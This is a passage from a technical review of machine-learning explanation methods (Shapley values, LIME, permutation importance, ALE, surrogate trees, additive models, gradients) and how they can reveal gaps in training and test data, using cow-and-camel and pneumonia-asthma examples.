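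Disagreement between models still matters for debugging. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reports that the predictions of 100 small neural networks trained on the same data varied much more away from that data than near it. A developer who refits the cow model from a different random starting point may therefore get a different attribution. Explaining several refitted models would be sensible, since large differences between their attributions suggest that the data do not determine which feature to use.

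### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

To compute marginal Shapley values, an explainer fills in missing features without regard to the features it keeps. For conditional Shapley values, it uses only values that are plausible given the kept features, so it would not combine "never married" with "husband". *A Unified Approach* defines SHAP values conditionally but then assumes that the features are independent, which makes the calculation marginal.

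The choice decides whether the explanation can expose a gap at all. Suppose the background consists of both data points, (0,0) and (1,1), in equal shares. At (1,1), the attributions are:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| x₂ | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
| x₁·x₂ | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

If the explainer keeps x₁ = 1, it has to fill in x₂ = 1, because (1,1) is the only data point with x₁ = 1. The conditional calculation never runs the model on a cow on sand, and it gives the same result for every model that fits the two data points.

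*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same two points and the model x₁ to argue for marginal values, because the conditional version gives a quarter of a point to x₂, which the model ignores. The paper treats the inputs as causes of the output, so removing a feature means intervening on the model's inputs, which need not preserve the correlations in the data. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, objects that marginal values involve implausible combinations of inputs, where the model's output has little practical relevance. Researchers often describe marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data.

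The marginal version is more useful for finding coverage gaps because it queries the model on the missing combinations. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues for the conditional version when the goal is to learn which features carry information about the prediction in the population behind the data. It also provides confidence intervals, which earlier software lacked, for a global importance measure built on conditional values. If the two versions disagree and estimation error is not the cause, the features depend on each other, and a developer could check whether some combinations are rare or missing.

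Conditional values also require an estimate of which feature values occur together, made from data that may have gaps. If none of an input's values occurs elsewhere in the data, an exact match finds only the input itself, and every feature gets equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this problem with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on records from a dataset of 442 patients. The model used only three of ten features, yet the conditional calculation gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical.

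Newer methods estimate the conditional distribution in other ways. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on many data tables, and calls the conditional version standard. Users may prefer a different version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant that draws each missing feature separately as the clearest, although it produces even more impossible combinations than the usual marginal method.

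### Background data and repeated runs

A developer also has to choose the background data. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice between training data and a fuller dataset makes little difference when their distributions match, but matters when the reference data have shifted away from the training distribution.

Some researchers choose background examples that resemble the case they want to explain. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this for unusual readings, so that the replacement values suit the context. But this can hide a shortcut, as when every background photograph for a cow on grass also shows grass.

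Choosing background examples at random adds further uncertainty. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times per prediction, with 100 background rows each time and the model held fixed. For one refused loan, two of the runs had none of their three most important features in common. For a neural network trained on the largest loan dataset, the feature that ranked highest on average came first in only 70.2% of runs, compared with 96–97% on two smaller datasets. KernelSHAP also chooses feature sets at random, which may account for part of this variation. Even confident predictions sometimes had unstable explanations.

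Replacing the random rows with a few cluster averages made the runs agree much more closely. But on the large loan dataset, the top three features found with these averages often differed from those found with the full training data as background. So agreement between runs shows that the sampling is stable, but a developer still has to decide whether the background suits the question.

LIME has a similar problem because it makes new altered copies on every run. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make it fairly robust to this randomness, but *Green LIME* (2025) found that instability was the most frequent criticism in later literature. The kernel width adds to the problem, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) says it is hard to set when there are many features. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) notes that a user who sees explanations change cannot tell whether the explainer or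 the model is responsible. SHAP was more stable than LIME in the tests reported in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures LIME's instability by running it several times on the same input and averaging the rank correlation between each pair of explanations. An average of 1 means that every run ranked the parts in the same order. If grass comes first in one run and seventh in the next, a developer should increase the number of altered copies before searching the training data for cows on sand.

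### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

An anchor, such as the rule "the background is grass", does not have to keep the prediction the same in every case. *MAnchors* (2025) takes the altered inputs that satisfy a rule and defines the rule's precision as the share of them that keep the original prediction. Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, looks for the shortest rule with high enough precision and estimates the precision by sampling.

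For the model x₂, "grass" is a perfect anchor at (1,1). For x₁·x₂, its precision depends on the altered inputs. If half of them have a camel's shape, the precision is 50%, but if the explainer fills in shapes only from training photographs with grass, the precision is 100%, because all of those photographs show cows. Anchor coverage also differs from dataset coverage, because a rule can apply to half of the altered inputs and still include kinds of photograph that nobody has taken. An advantage of anchors is that a developer can turn the rule directly into a count, here the number of training photographs with grass that show anything other than a cow.

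Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, recommend counterfactual explanations for people who want to know how to reverse an unfavourable decision. These explanations change an input just enough to change its prediction, and they can also point to missing data more directly than attributions do. For the cow on grass, the nearest counterfactual under the model x₂ is a cow on sand, a photograph missing from the data. Under x₁·x₂, a cow on sand and a camel on grass are equally near. Under the fourth model, which predicts "cow" when either feature is present, the nearest counterfactual is a camel on sand. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish the two models that had the same attributions.

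When the nearest counterfactual lies where there are no training examples, the model's change of answer rests on extrapolation. That counterfactual may describe a real kind of case that nobody collected, or an impossible one. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) tried to identify such counterfactuals in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same predicted class, without the prediction changing along the way. Across four datasets, between 29% and 81% of test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. On a dataset of iris flowers, 41% of inputs did, but on average only 0.05% of the counterfactuals sampled around an input were unjustified. On a dataset about reoffending, the average was 26.6%.

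However, their test does not measure whether the counterfactual is near any data. If the two features can vary continuously and the model answers "cow" whenever x₂ is above ½, the cow on sand at (1,0) connects to the camel on sand at (0,0) through a region where the answer is always "camel", so it counts as justified even though there is no cow on sand in the data. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never has unjustified counterfactuals, and this holds no matter how much data is missing. A developer looking for gaps should also check the distance to the nearest training example.

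### Why one explanation cannot measure a gap

The calculation that gave (0,1) for the background model used four model outputs. It did not use the number of training photographs or how often cows stand on sand where the model is deployed, so the result would be the same whether swapped photographs made up 0.1% or 20% of deployment data.

Using the whole training set as background data makes attributions depend on how often features occur, but does not reveal which combinations of features are missing. For the background model, which uses only the grass or sand in a photograph, the marginal attribution of grass in a photograph with grass is 1 minus the share of training photographs with grass. Suppose one training set has 90 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand and 100 camels on sand, and another has 90 cows on grass and 110 camels on sand. The attribution of grass is 0.55 in both cases, although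 only the second set has no cows on sand. Explaining many predictions and grouping similar explanations can show how common a pattern is, but only among the inputs chosen.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a fault they had not planted. A classifier trained on posts from online discussion groups distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", a word from the message header that has nothing to do with either subject. They had to count the training posts containing the word to learn how misleading it was. It appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. They also collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifier elsewhere, and its accuracy on them was 57.3%.

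## What can a global, model-agnostic explanation show about training and test data?

A global explainer can show how much a shortcut such as the word "Posting" matters across all the posts a developer has. The result depends on the dataset, so comparing results from two datasets can also point to differences between the datasets.

### How permutation importance works

Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001. *Permutation Feature Importance*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes a version that works on any model:

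1. Compute the model's average error, e = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where L measures how wrong one prediction is.
2. Shuffle column j, leave the other columns and the labels in place, and compute the error again.
3. Repeat step 2 several times, because each shuffle gives a slightly different result, and call the average eⱼ.
4. Take the difference eⱼ − e as the importance of feature j. Some developers use the ratio eⱼ/e instead.

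A feature that predicts the label well can still have zero importance if the model doesn't use it. *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual for the software library scikit-learn, warns that the method measures a feature's importance to a particular model, not its intrinsic predictive value.

### Training data or test data?

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will return within a month. One column is a record number that the hospital assigned at random, and the model has memorised the outcome that goes with each number. Shuffling that column gives these invented results:

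| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Test data | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

In the training data, shuffling attaches each number to a different patient, so the model often returns the wrong patient's outcome. The test patients have numbers that were not in the training data, so the model relies on the other columns, with or without the shuffle. Accuracy can therefore be lower on the shuffled training data than on the test data.

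The difference shows that the model relies on the record number in training but gains nothing from it on new patients. It does not show that any kind of patient is missing from the training data. The 0.60 is also not a measure of how accurate the model would be without the column, because a retrained model could make better use of the other columns.

The same results could also arise if the training hospital had given low numbers to emergency patients and the test hospital had not. The column would then really have predicted the outcome at the training hospital but not at the test hospital. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022), which studies credit scoring, likewise attributes gaps between training and test scores to at least two causes: poor control of the model's complexity, or a shift in the features between the samples.

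The developer can distinguish memorisation from a changed relation by holding back part of the training data, refitting the model on the rest and computing the column's importance on the held-out part. A value near zero points to memorisation. A clearly positive value means that the column predicts the outcome within the training source, so the relation probably changed between the training and test sources. If the training and test data came from one random split, memorisation is the more likely explanation even before this check.

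Zero importance on the test data also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature there. Shuffling the feature's values may correct as many predictions as it spoils, leaving accuracy unchanged. Counting how many predictions change would show whether the model uses the feature, and it requires no labels.

Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data, usually inflates feature importance measured on those data. In *PFI*, Dankers trained boosted decision trees on four features that all affected the label. With a well-tuned model, shuffling the most important feature multiplied the error by about 2.4 on test data and 4 on training data. When Dankers made the model overfit, the importance values spread much further apart on training data and hardly changed on test data, but the features kept the same order. In simulations with 100 examples, *A Generalized Variable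 Importance Metric and Estimator* (2022) found that importance computed from training error was biased for overfitted models, especially for features with no real effect.

Molnar's chapter recommends computing feature importance on data that the model has not seen, as does mlr3's *Model Interpretation*, a guide to another software package. Dankers thinks the choice of data depends on whether you want to know what the model has learned to use (training data) or what helps on new cases (test data). A developer looking for faults in the data should compute importance on both. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) suggests that features with high importance on training data but not on validation data, another held-out set, may be a source of overfitting.

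But similar results on the training and test data are not reassuring if both sets share a gap. For the model that tells cows from camels by background alone, shuffling the backgrounds gives about half the photographs the wrong background. Accuracy falls from 100% to about 50% on both sets, so the results agree, but neither set contains a cow on sand.

### Three kinds of curve

Permutation importance gives one number per feature and does not show whether raising the feature raises the prediction. For that, developers draw curves. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots f(v, rest of row i) for one row i as the chosen feature takes each value v, and partial dependence averages these curves over all n rows:

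PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, rest of row i).

*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, also from Molnar's textbook, illustrates the weakness of this average with a model of house prices. Computing the partial dependence at a living area of 30 square metres means setting every house to that size, including houses with ten rooms. Averaging only over houses of about that size avoids these unrealistic combinations but mixes the effect of area with the effect of the number of rooms. Even if only the number of rooms affected the price, this average would rise with area, because larger houses have more rooms.

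Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems in many cases. The program calculates them as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that hold equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

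For a house of about 30 square metres, the model might therefore make one prediction at 31 and another at 29, keeping the house's real number of rooms in both. Subtracting one prediction from the other removes the contribution of the rooms if the two features don't interact. Apley (2016) introduced the method in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* and noted that partial dependence takes 25 times as many model runs for a curve with 50 points.

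All three kinds of curve describe the model. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) points out that no theory connects partial dependence and permutation importance to the process that produced the data.

### Querying the model where it had no data

Molnar's chapter on ALE uses a simple model to show the problem with strongly correlated features. The model's output is x₁ + x₂, except when x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is below 0.3, when it is always 2. The two features nearly always have similar values, so no row falls in that region, and measuring error on the data can't detect the exception.

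Suppose x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Partial dependence sets x₁ to the same value in every row, including the 30% with x₂ below 0.3. When that value passes 0.7, the output for those rows jumps from about 0.85, on average, to 2. This raises the curve by 0.3 × 1.15, or about 0.35, even though no real row combines such values of x₁ and x₂. The ALE curve stays straight because, at 0.7, it uses only rows with x₁ already near 0.7, and their x₂ is near 0.7 too.

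Shuffling a column creates the same unseen combinations. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* shows the effect on a random forest, which averages many decision trees, when the label is x₁ plus noise and x₂ is only correlated with x₁. Within the data, the trees can split on either feature with similar results. In the corners with no data, the choice of feature changes the prediction, and some trees use x₁ while others use x₂. Shuffling moves rows into those corners, so x₂ receives more importance than it deserves.

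The paper reports a similar disagreement in real bicycle-rental records with 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when the researchers shuffled its values and kept the original forest, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Retraining avoids the extrapolation because the new model learns to ignore the shuffled column.

Correlation can also reduce a feature's importance. In an example from Molnar's chapter on permutation importance, a random forest predicts rain, and its most important feature is the temperature at 8 a.m. Adding the temperature at 9 a.m. splits the importance between the two, and both drop to the middle of the ranking. A developer who checks only the top three features for measurement errors would then miss the temperature readings.

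Several alternatives keep the altered rows close to the data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) convert the values to a normal scale, predict each feature from the others, and shuffle only the part left unexplained. With two features correlated at 0.95, the new points stayed within the cloud of original ones. Conditional importance of this kind measures only the information that a feature doesn't share with others. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that it often differs drastically from ordinary permutation importance. For a linear model with two features correlated at 0.9, conditional importance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the ordinary value, according to the formulas in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

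The unrestricted versions have the same advantage as marginal Shapley values for finding coverage gaps, because they also run the model on the missing combinations. The table shows their results for the four cow and camel models, which all score 100% on data containing only cows on grass and camels on sand. An output of 1 means "cow", and the arrows show the output as the background changes from sand to grass.

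| Model | Loss of accuracy when backgrounds are shuffled | Partial dependence | ICE for a cow | ICE for a camel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0 | ½ → ½ | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Background only | ½ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Cow's shape and grass | ¼ | 0 → ½ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Cow's shape or grass | ¼ | ½ → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Permutation importance cannot distinguish the last two models, and partial dependence distinguishes them only by the height of its curve, which many programs remove by centring. The ICE curves contain every output, including those for a cow on sand and a camel on grass. Conditional shuffling would exchange backgrounds only among photographs of the same animal, which all have the same background here, so none of the four models would perform worse.

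### Where accumulated local effects still fail

ALE extrapolates less only if its intervals are narrow compared with the spread of the data. The background has no values between sand and grass, so the program has to move some animal to a background it never had. Where a numerical feature has few rows, the intervals are wide, and moving a row to the end of one may take it outside the data. Borgonovo and colleagues list ALE among the methods affected by extrapolation, but they also build one of their measures on it because it keeps new points close to real ones.

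Each interval also uses different rows. If living area is strongly correlated with the number of rooms, the left end of its curve describes small houses with few rooms and the right end describes large houses with many. The whole curve therefore does not show how the prediction for one house would change if its living area increased.

A harder problem arises when correlated features also interact, so that the effect of one depends on the other. *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020) studied a linear model with an interaction term. Its partial dependence on x₂ was 210 + 0.5x₂ whatever the correlation between the features. The ALE curves for the same model bent in opposite directions depending on the correlation in the data. Apart from a constant, the curve was 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂² at a correlation of −0.9 and −1.3x₂ + 0.018x₂² at 0.9.

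Grömping concludes that ALE is defective. Apley argues that when interactions are strong and features are dependent, it is unclear whether a separate curve for one feature means anything. Molnar's rule of thumb is to use ALE when the features correlate and the two curves differ. Someone searching for gaps should keep both curves, because a difference may indicate that the model behaves differently outside the data. The difference may also come from an interaction, so the next step is to check where the rows lie in feature space.

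### Marking where the data are

A histogram under the curve is a common way to show how many rows have each value of a feature. It would not help with the cows and camels, because it would show 100 photographs with grass and 100 with sand. The missing photographs are combinations of animal and background, so the developer has to mark the data separately for each ICE curve.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* draws each ICE curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible given the row's other features. In its simulation, the researchers knew the distribution and used a band of two standard deviations as the plausible range. With real data, a developer has to estimate that range, for example from the training rows whose other features are most similar. Averaging only the solid parts is a mistake because the average then covers different rows at different points along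 the curve, which mixes the effect of one feature with that of another.

Grömping's simpler method is to mark each ICE curve with a point at the row's actual value. In a simulation with two features correlated at −0.9, a correctly specified linear model explained 96.2% of the variation in the 2,000 rows, and a random forest explained 95.3%. Over an even grid that included corners with no data, the mean squared error was 0.044 for the linear model and 336 for the forest. The forest's partial dependence curve was almost flat, although the true one rose. The points showed that this was because the ICE curves rose near real rows but fell elsewhere, and the average consisted mostly of the falling parts.

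A stratified plot divides the rows by a correlated feature and draws a separate average for each group, using only the range of values found in that group. Grömping applied this to 392 cars, whose horsepower and engine displacement had a correlation of about 0.9. Fuel economy fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. The curve for the most powerful cars began with a sharper drop, but it was based on few data points.

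The developer can look for a coverage gap by adding deployment inputs, which need no labels, to the same plot. If many fall on the unsupported parts of the curves, the model is extrapolating in deployment. If the developer expects the inputs to change but has no new ones yet, Molnar's chapter recommends simulating the expected data and computing ALE on them.

Plots become impractical when dependence involves many features, and pairwise correlations can miss it. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation may have distorted a feature's permutation importance. In one simulation, two features that depended on each other received p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median p-value for the independent features was well above 0.5. The test indicates which features to examine but does not identify the missing combinations of feature values.

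### Surrogate trees and their leaves

To make a global surrogate tree, a developer runs the original model f on many inputs and trains a small decision tree g to predict f's outputs rather than the true labels. The tree divides the inputs into groups, called leaves, that a person can describe in a few words.

Fidelity measures how closely the tree imitates the model. For classes, it is the share of inputs on which the two agree. For numerical outputs, a common measure is

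R² = 1 − Σ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the model's average output. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the tree does no better than always predicting that average. The developer should compute fidelity on inputs that the tree did not learn from, and again on deployment inputs. If it is much lower on the deployment inputs, the tree does not describe how the model behaves in use.

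The developer then counts how many training rows and deployment inputs fall in each leaf. Suppose the hospital's tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Training rows | Deployment inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 6,200 (62%) | 2,600 (52%) |
| 65 or over, at most five medicines | 3,780 (37.8%) | 1,650 (33%) |
| 65 or over, more than five medicines | 20 (0.2%) | 750 (15%) |

The last leaf is 75 times as common in use as in training, and the model's predictions for it depend on 20 training patients or on extrapolation from other groups. This is good evidence of a coverage gap, but the model may still predict well for these patients. The hospital needs outcomes for a sample of the 750 to find out.

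Such a leaf may not appear, because a tree trained only on the training rows cannot have a leaf that contains none of them, and many programs do not allow very small leaves. The tree may separate the new group if it is trained on the model's outputs for both the training and test inputs.

The tree also splits only where the model's output changes. For the cow model that uses only the background, a single split between grass and sand gives perfect fidelity, and each leaf holds half the training photographs. If the two animals are equally common in deployment and 20% of each animal's photographs have the other's usual background, each leaf also holds half the deployment photographs. Comparing the leaf counts therefore doesn't reveal the cows on sand, which are in the same leaf as most of the camels. The developer can find them by counting each animal separately within each leaf, or by training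 a different tree to separate training inputs from deployment inputs.

### Small groups and missing columns

If shuffling a feature cuts accuracy from 100% to 50% for 1% of patients and has no effect on the rest, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. That drop may be smaller than the variation between shuffles.

For the model x₁x₂, with both features averaging zero, the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat because opposite effects cancel out. Shuffling x₁ still changes the predictions, so when a feature has high importance but a flat curve, the ICE curves are worth checking. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE plots because the average hides such individual relationships. It also suggests drawing them for data the model was not trained on. In a plot of thousands of curves, though, a few unusual ones are easy to miss, and a random sample may leave them out.

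A feature's importance can also differ between groups. Molnar's chapter includes a model that predicts the sex of penguins. Shuffling body mass across all the birds multiplied the model's error by 15.4. Shuffling within each species showed that body mass mattered greatly for Gentoo penguins and much less for Chinstraps. It also avoided giving a heavy Gentoo's mass to a light Adélie, although some unlikely combinations of mass and flipper length remained.

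None of these methods can show anything about a feature that nobody recorded. If the hospital's table has no column for the language a patient speaks, the methods cannot shuffle language, plot a curve for it or split on it in a surrogate tree. The explanation may instead attribute the effect of language to a related feature that was recorded, such as postcode, without showing that postcode stands in for language.

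A column with only one value causes a similar problem. If every training and test photograph has the tag "day", shuffling the tags changes nothing, so the tag's importance is zero however badly the model handles night photographs. A developer can still set the tag to "night" and run the model, but the picture itself is still a daytime one, so this doesn't test the model on night photographs.

Someone who suspects that an unrecorded feature matters therefore has to record it first, though the model does not need it as an input. Once the hospital has recorded each test patient's language, it can compute the error and the permutation importance separately for each language.

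## What do model-specific explainers add by looking inside?

An unrecorded fact can still affect the values in a recorded column. In the best-known case, several pneumonia models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Researchers noticed this because one of the models was simple enough to read.

### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their values:

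g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

Here E[y] is the predicted average outcome, such as the probability of death, and g converts it to the scale on which the model adds the curves' values. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the log odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The fitting program shifts each curve to average zero over the training data, so a positive value raises the predicted risk and a negative value lowers it.

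Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to pneumonia records. A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. For an otherwise average patient, being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to about 13.6%, and being under 50 subtracts about 0.25, which lowers it to about 8%. The model also has ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a person can view as coloured grids.

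On the log-odds scale, a partial dependence plot of a GAM without pair terms has the same shape as the model's own curve, because the other features only shift the plot up or down. Reading the model's curves directly still helps because they show everything the model does, with no interactions hidden by averaging. A doctor who dislikes a curve can also redraw it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. A less accurate system produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

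The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk of dying fell below that of pneumonia patients in general. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might also have learned that pregnancy lowered risk, if pregnant women had received more aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but let them change its weight by hand.

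Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their additive model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). It predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the last two groups, like the asthma patients, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

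The 46 features cover each patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not treatment in intensive care, so the benefit of that care appeared in the model as an effect of asthma.

Accuracy on held-out patients could not show this because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same kind of care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about the test patients but badly underestimates the risk of sending such a patient home, which is the decision it was meant to support. This is a shared gap because neither the training set nor the test set shows what usually happens to patients with asthma who don't get that care.

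A repair might even lower the test score. Deleting the asthma curve would probably reduce the AUC a little, because the curve captures a pattern that holds among the test patients. Deletion also only sets the effect of asthma to zero, although asthma raises an untreated patient's risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest redrawing the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the records give no reliable figure for how much. Dropping the asthma column and refitting the model could be worse, because a correlated feature such as wheezing might reproduce part of the pattern.

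They also found a simpler fault using the same model. Its curve for heart rate was high below 30 and above 125 but oddly flat from 40 to 120. When they checked the data, they found no patient with a recorded heart rate in that range. The record contained 0 for 91% of patients, either because nobody had measured their heart rate or because staff had assumed it was normal. If a hospital entered a real measurement of 72, the model would have to predict in a range with no training or test patients.

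### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) made this kind of investigation systematic in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. A patient's biological risk usually changes smoothly as a laboratory value rises, so a sudden step or unexpected fall in the risk curve suggests that doctors start or intensify a treatment at that value.

They use two tests. One replaces the curve near a possible threshold with a straight line and measures how much worse the model then fits the outcomes. The other checks for peaks, where the curve changes from rising to falling, but not for dips, because the bottom of a dip is usually the healthy range.

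In pneumonia records collected from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. Researchers then compared three collections of intensive-care records that span three decades at one hospital, the newest of which contains 76,540 hospital stays.

| Feature | Pattern in the risk curve | Change over the years |
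|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure | Sharp rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL | Much smaller in recent records |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remains clear |
| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L, although such levels are dangerous | Present in all three collections |
| Creatinine, another kidney measure | Risk peaks at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger in the newest records |

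The newest records include treatments, which the pneumonia data lacked, so the researchers could compare them with the model's curves. Patients received more water and electrolytes where the sodium curve turned down. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. This makes treatment a convincing explanation, though Lengerich and colleagues say prospective studies would be needed to establish cause. Some jumps may also come from sparse data. In the 2015 pneumonia model, for instance, risk jumped at ages 67 and 86, but the error bars were narrow only around the jump at 67.

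The choice of model also affects how much detail the curves show. Both studies built their curves from small decision trees, which can represent a sudden step. Caruana and colleagues also fitted smooth splines to the pneumonia data, but these missed much of the detail.

### What TreeSHAP gains from tree structure

Many accurate tree models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, which nobody can read as a whole. To find the output when only some features are known, TreeSHAP sends the input down each tree. It follows the input's own branch at splits on known features and both branches at splits on unknown ones, weighting each of the two by the share of training examples that took it. It tracks all the possible sets of known features in one pass instead of trying each set separately. Because TreeSHAP doesn't sample, repeated runs give identical results, unlike the KernelSHAP runs that Hwang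 and colleagues compared.

The result is exact only for this way of filling in unknown features. A branch that 1 in 100 training examples took gets a weight of only 1%, so the model's behaviour for a rare combination of features may hardly affect the attribution. Another version of TreeSHAP uses background data instead. But many tree libraries store the number of training examples that reached each branch. A hospital that has bought a model without its training records can use these counts to see how few examples support a prediction.

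### Gradients and heat maps

For a neural network, the most basic internal explanation is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in an image and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs, whereas KernelSHAP may need thousands of runs for one photograph.

Gradients can miss features that matter. In the earlier model x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, either a cow's shape or grass is enough. If both features can vary continuously between 0 and 1, the gradient is 1 − x₂ for x₁ and 1 − x₁ for x₂. Both gradients are 0 for a cow on grass, because removing a little of either feature changes nothing when the other is enough.

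Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the model x₁x₂, with the camel on sand (0,0) as the reference and the cow on grass (1,1) as the input, the calculation is short:

1. The points on the line are (α, α), with α running from 0 to 1.
2. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line.
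3. The average of α from 0 to 1 is ½.
4. Multiplying by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives ½.

The calculation for x₂ is the same. The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference. In general, attributions from integrated gradients add up to this difference.

| Model | Gradient for a cow on grass | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (shape only) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
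| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| x₁x₂ (both needed) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (either is enough) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |

Integrated gradients expose the model that uses only the background. Like Shapley values, they can't distinguish the last two models, but plain gradients can. Neither gradient method runs the model on a cow on sand. The cow's shape and the grass fade together along the line that integrated gradients follow, and a real network may behave quite differently away from that line.

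Like background data, the reference input can hide a shortcut. With a black reference image, black pixels get an attribution of zero, even if a camera-trap model has learned that dark photographs usually show foxes.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Each map Aᵏ in a late layer of a convolutional network shows where one learned pattern occurs in the photograph. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the cow score over each map to get a weight wₖ, then computes max(0, Σ wₖAᵏ) at each position. These maps often have only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, so one cell may include both a cow's legs and the grass around them.

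Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. In its simplest form, each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a grass detector supplied 3 of a unit's total input of 4, it gets three quarters of that unit's share. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the effect of the network's constant terms.

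All these methods show where the evidence is in an image, but not what it is. If a heat map highlights a patch of grass, the grass may matter for its colour, its texture or its position at the bottom of the photograph, and each possibility suggests collecting different photographs. Grouping the heat maps of many predictions can help show which patterns recur.

### Testing for a concept

Concept activation vectors let a developer test for a named concept, such as grass. The developer collects photographs of grass and a random set of other photographs, and records the network's activity at one layer for both sets. The developer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the grass side.

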